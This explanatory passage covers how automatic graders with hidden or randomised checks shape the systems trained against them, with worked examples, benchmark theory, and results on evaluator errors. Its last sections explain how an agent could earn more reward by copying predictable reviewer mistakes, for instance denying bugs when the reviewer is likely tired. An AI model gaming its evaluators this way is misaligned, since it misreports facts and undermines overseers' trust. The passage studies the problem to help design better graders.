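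If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. A swap changes the accuracy only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, 44 were of this kind, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the right patient. If the decisions had been interchangeable, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a billion times.

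The doctors' decisions were nevertheless right just 55% of the time, while a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, including nearly all of those who needed it, but many of the admissions were unnecessary. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that they had extra information.

The test doesn't show whether the hidden information is fixed or specific to each instance. It also works only if the decision doesn't affect the outcome, and admitting a patient to hospital could prevent a bad outcome.

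Identical cases can also be hard to find. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the patients by the same nine characteristics and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. These groups are enough to show that doctors add information on average, but not to show which patients they add it for. With something as varied as computer code, there may be no identical pairs.

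Their solution is to group cases so that no model in a chosen class can predict much about the outcome within a group. Seven groups were enough for simple decision trees, and the doctors' decisions still carried information that the trees lacked.

This makes the test more practical but weakens its conclusion, as an experiment with chest X-rays illustrates. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. Neither side was clearly better overall. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapse for 148 of the 500 patients (29.6%), and some of those patients didn't have one. Three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of these misdiagnosed patients. Each radiologist was also more accurate than every algorithm on the group of 148, by a standard measure.

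Like the algorithms, the radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no extra information about the patients. They must have read the images differently, and a better algorithm might learn to do the same. The correct answers were the majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of the radiologists' advantage may also have come from conventions radiologists share.

A developer can adapt this approach to graders by comparing verdicts on submissions that look alike, first within a task and then between tasks. In the course, for example, two submissions might both fail only check 7. If all exercises share one list, the two verdicts always match. If each exercise has its own list, the verdicts match within an exercise but differ 37.5% of the time between exercises. If the list is redrawn for every grading, the verdicts differ 37.5% of the time in both cases. The comparison is misleading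 if the submissions differ in a way that the grader can detect but the developer has overlooked.

The table shows the result to expect from each test if the grader has only one kind of secret. Real graders often have several kinds, which produce a mixture of these results.

| Test | Shared secret | Task-specific secret | Fresh secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same submission twice | Verdicts agree | Verdicts agree | Verdicts sometimes differ |
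| Plot error against training data | Falls on all tasks | Falls on old tasks, levels off on new ones | Levels off on all tasks |
| Give a trained imitator the secret | Little gain | Gain on new tasks | Gain on all tasks |
| Compare submissions that look identical | Verdicts agree | Verdicts agree within a task, may differ between tasks | Verdicts may differ even within a task |

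## What each kind of secret does to a system trained against the grader

Developers also use graders to train the systems that write the submissions. Such a system only needs to learn which kinds of submission pass more often, and it can do this even if the grader draws a fresh secret every time. Unlike an imitator, it doesn't need to know whether a particular submission will pass.

### Why averages are enough

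In the course that redraws its checklist for every grading, a program that would fail one check passes the grading 75% of the time, and one that would fail two passes 55.8% of the time. If the grader marks each program 100 times, the better program will have the higher pass rate more than 99% of the time.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives what several training methods maximise when each answer either passes or fails. Let t be the probability that the system's answer to a task passes. The simplest method, REINFORCE, maximises the average of t over all tasks. Rejection sampling, which trains the system only on its passing answers, comes close to maximising the average of log t, and GRPO comes close to maximising the average of arcsin √t. All three functions rise with t, so on any one task, each method pushes the system towards whatever passes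 more often.

The methods weigh tasks differently. Under log t, raising the pass rate on a hard task from 10% to 11% counts nearly eight times as much as raising it from 80% to 81% on an easy one, while REINFORCE counts the two gains equally. The paper assumes that each task has a fixed set of correct answers, but the argument also works for random verdicts if t averages over the grader's secrets as well as the system's answers.

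Noise still makes training slower. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automatic graders, gives a simple formula for the cost. Suppose a grader passes bad answers with probability ρ⁺ and fails good ones with probability ρ⁻, regardless of anything else about the answer. The difference between the average reward for a good answer and for a bad one is then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

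If 10% of bad answers pass and 20% of good ones fail, J is 0.7. The training signal points in the same direction as with a perfect grader but is 70% as strong, so the system needs roughly twice as many gradings to detect the same improvement. The formula is exact for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, because that division changes the signal's scale.

### Ten checks or forty

Fixed and fresh secrets give a system very different incentives. The table shows how often the system passes, assuming the checks it satisfies include the ten on the fixed list.

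| Checks the system satisfies | Pass rate with the same ten checks every time | Pass rate with ten new checks each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | about 1 in 848 million |
| 20 | 100% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 100% | 3.5% |
| 39 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

The system can ignore the other 30 checks if the list is fixed. If the grader draws a fresh list each time, a system that skips any one check loses a quarter of its passes, so training rewards it for satisfying all 40 checks, but not for anything else. If none of the 40 tests for leaked passwords, a program that leaks them will pass as often as a safe one.

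If each exercise has its own list, the incentive depends on how often training repeats the exercises. On a new exercise, the system has to satisfy all 40 checks to be sure of passing. If training repeats the same exercises, the system can learn each list and skip the other checks, just as models can memorise hidden tests.

Fresh lists also make it harder to get started, because a system receives almost no reward early in training. One that satisfies 20 checks passes about once in 4,600 attempts, and satisfying a twenty-first only raises this to once in 2,400. The grader can fix the lack of early reward by scoring the share of drawn checks that a submission satisfies, so that each additional check always adds 2.5 percentage points to the average score. But the last check is then worth only 2.5 points instead of 25, so a system with limited capacity has less incentive to satisfy a difficult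 one.

### When to announce what will be tested

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea that hidden tests encourage broad preparation to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote about civil service exams in 1830. Bentham argued that if candidates didn't know which part of the field an exam would cover, aptitude would be "of equal necessity in relation to every part".

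However, people may respond to a hidden test by not preparing at all. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares the problem to deterring speeding. Suppose the police can patrol only one of ten roads, and the fine is $100. If they keep the location secret, speeding costs $10 on average on every road. A driver who gains $5 per road from speeding will obey the limit on all ten, while a driver who gains $20 will speed on all ten. If the police announce the location, both drivers will obey the limit there and speed on the other nine roads. Secrecy therefore deters the first driver more, while an announcement deters the second more.

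Lazear concludes that the best rule for a test depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. When students find learning difficult, schools should announce exactly what the test requires.

The same thing can happen in the programming course. Suppose the effort of satisfying one check is worth 3% of a pass to a student. Satisfying ten known checks takes effort worth 30% of a pass, which is worthwhile. With fresh lists, satisfying all 40 checks would take effort worth 120% of a pass, and satisfying 30 would take 90% for a 3.5% chance of passing, so the student will do nothing. If the effort per check is worth only 2% of a pass, satisfying all 40 takes 80%, and a student who faces fresh lists will satisfy them all.

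### Hiding how much each task counts

Ederer and colleagues study a different kind of secrecy, in which an employee knows what the employer will measure but not how much each measure will count. The employee has two tasks, and only the employee knows which is easier. The employer wants effort on both but can pay only by a linear formula, which adds up measured performance on each task at a set rate. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published formulas can get both employees who find the first task easier and employees who find the second easier to work on both tasks.

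Their alternative is to write two pay formulas, one favouring each task, and let a coin toss decide which one applies. The employee chooses how to work without knowing the result. Someone who does only the easier task might be paid very little, so an employee who dislikes risk will put some effort into both.

This can work better than published formulas only if three conditions hold:

- The employee knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't.
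- The employee dislikes risk enough to spread effort between the tasks.
- The employer values balanced effort enough to pay the higher wages that compensate the employee for the risk.

Even then, the random scheme isn't always better. Ederer and colleagues prove that it can be better when, for example, the employee finds one task only slightly easier than the other.

The second condition is a problem for AI training, because a system that maximises its average reward is indifferent to risk. Suppose one formula pays $1 per unit of the first task and 20 cents per unit of the second, and the other formula reverses these rates. A unit of either task earns 60 cents on average, so the system will respond as if the employer had published a rate of 60 cents for both, and do only the easier task.

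The redrawn checklist avoids this problem because a submission has to satisfy all ten drawn checks, so good work on one can't make up for failing another. The uncertainty itself adds nothing, since a system that maximises its average reward would have the same incentives if the grader published each submission's pass probability and used it as the score. If the grader ran all 40 checks every time, the incentive would be even stronger, because a system that skipped one would never pass. Drawing ten at random is a substitute that takes less grading work, as long as the system can't see the draw before it submits.

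### Randomised benchmarks

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a company that trains an AI system to do well on a benchmark. Society cares about many tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of them, and the company may know others. The evaluator publishes its method, the company trains its system to get the highest expected score, and then the evaluator tests it. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to work on anything else, even if other tasks matter more to society.

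Suppose the evaluator instead draws a single task at random from its own collection, and the company doesn't know what the collection contains. The company will then prepare for every task that it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to society, compared with the best possible system, is at most

4B × TV(µ, π)

Here µ describes how much each task matters, and π describes how likely the company thinks each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance, the share of weight that would have to move to make the two match. B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on any one task. If the company misplaces 5% of the weight, the loss is at most 0.2B. If it misplaces 25% or more, the result guarantees nothing, since the loss can't exceed B anyway.

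The guarantee depends on what the company believes the evaluator can test, not on what the evaluator can actually test. An evaluator with 20 tasks benefits if the company thinks the evaluator has 200. A system that learns only from verdicts is harder to bluff, because the grader never rewards a skill it doesn't test.

Companies' beliefs also change as they see more tests. Each draw is new, but the collection it comes from works like a shared secret and gradually leaks. Truong and colleagues consider a company whose beliefs start out matching what society cares about. If there are N possible tasks and the company has seen m draws, the loss is at most

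4B × m/(m + N)

With 1,000 possible tasks and ten draws per round, this limit is about 0.04B after one round and 0.36B after ten. After 34 rounds it exceeds B and guarantees nothing. Testing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier.

As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding and adding neglected tasks, for example by following up users' complaints. They simulated this with 400 MMLU-Pro questions, described in terms of eight underlying skills. The evaluator initially knew only questions that tested four of the skills. Without these additions, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator tested more questions per round. With them, the loss rose at first and then fell.

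The simulated company always chose the best response to its beliefs, but real companies may be slower to exploit a benchmark. Evaluators may also struggle to add tasks quickly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

Keeping a benchmark private can also backfire. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues draw two warnings from research on people who adapt to hidden scoring rules. Companies that pool their results can work out a fixed hidden test, which gives them an advantage. An evaluator that misjudges what companies believe about its hidden rule may also get less accurate results than if it had published the rule. The paper recommends keeping the questions private but publishing what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so.

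### Mistakes common to every draw

Fresh secrets can't correct a mistake that affects every draw, which is the main objection to relying on them. Suppose a grader runs 20 random tests and gets the expected answers from a reference program that is wrong on 5% of inputs. A correct program passes all 20 only 36% of the time, while one that copies the reference program's mistakes always passes. Training will therefore favour the copy. Running more tests makes this worse, since a correct program would pass 100 tests only 0.6% of the time.

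Now suppose the reference program is sound, but random faults corrupt 5% of the expected answers. A correct program still passes all 20 tests only 36% of the time, but no other program can do better. These faults slow training without rewarding wrong answers.

*Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A system can learn to trigger such errors only if its answers have that property often enough for training to reinforce it. A weakness that shows up in one attempt in a million may never affect training.

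In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about predictable mistakes. In their model, an evaluator rewards an AI agent when the agent's answer to a question matches the evaluator's own best guess. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most likely to be true.

Friedl and colleagues say that an evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely answer to some training question differs from the answer that is most likely true. They prove that an agent that earns the highest possible reward must then be dishonest. It has to give the evaluator's most likely answer, but an agent this capable must also have an accurate picture of the world, so it knows that a different answer is more likely to be true.

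Suppose an agent has to say whether programs contain bugs, and a human reviewer misses 80% of a certain kind of bug. When the agent recognises such a bug, answering "no bug" earns a reward 80% of the time, and the honest answer earns one 20% of the time.

The result changes if the mistakes depend on something the agent can't see. Suppose the reviewer misses bugs only when tired, which is 20% of the time, and the agent can't tell when that is. The honest answer now earns a reward 80% of the time, so it is the best choice. But if the agent could see when each review took place, and the reviewer was always tired after midnight, the agent would do better to deny the bugs after midnight.

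The honest answer is the best choice only if the evaluator is more likely to be right than wrong on every kind of question the agent can distinguish. Hiding the cause of the evaluator's mistakes doesn't guarantee this. If the reviewer were tired 60% of the time, "no bug" would be the better answer even though the agent could never tell when the reviewer was tired.

The same condition applies to a grader that picks a reviewer at random for each answer. If each kind of bug escapes a different 20% of the reviewers, honesty earns a reward 80% of the time for every kind. If one kind escapes 60% of the reviewers, random selection still rewards the agent for denying bugs of that kind. An agent usually can't predict an error in one task's answer key when it first sees the task, but it can learn the error if training repeats the task.

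The theorem assumes that the agent gives the best possible answers for its reward and keeps doing so when circumstances change. It also assumes that the best way of answering depends on those circumstances, and that the agent's answers don't influence the facts that determine its reward. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. A less capable system might copy the evaluator's mistakes without knowing that they are mistakes, which would make it wrong but not dishonest.

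Removing every reviewer mistake from training doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose the reviewer judges all the training programs correctly but would misjudge more subtle ones. During training, an honest agent and one that predicts the reviewer's judgments give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favour either of two equally capable agents could produce either one. The proof doesn't show how likely each outcome is, and it covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest also trying feedback based on what happens inside the agent.
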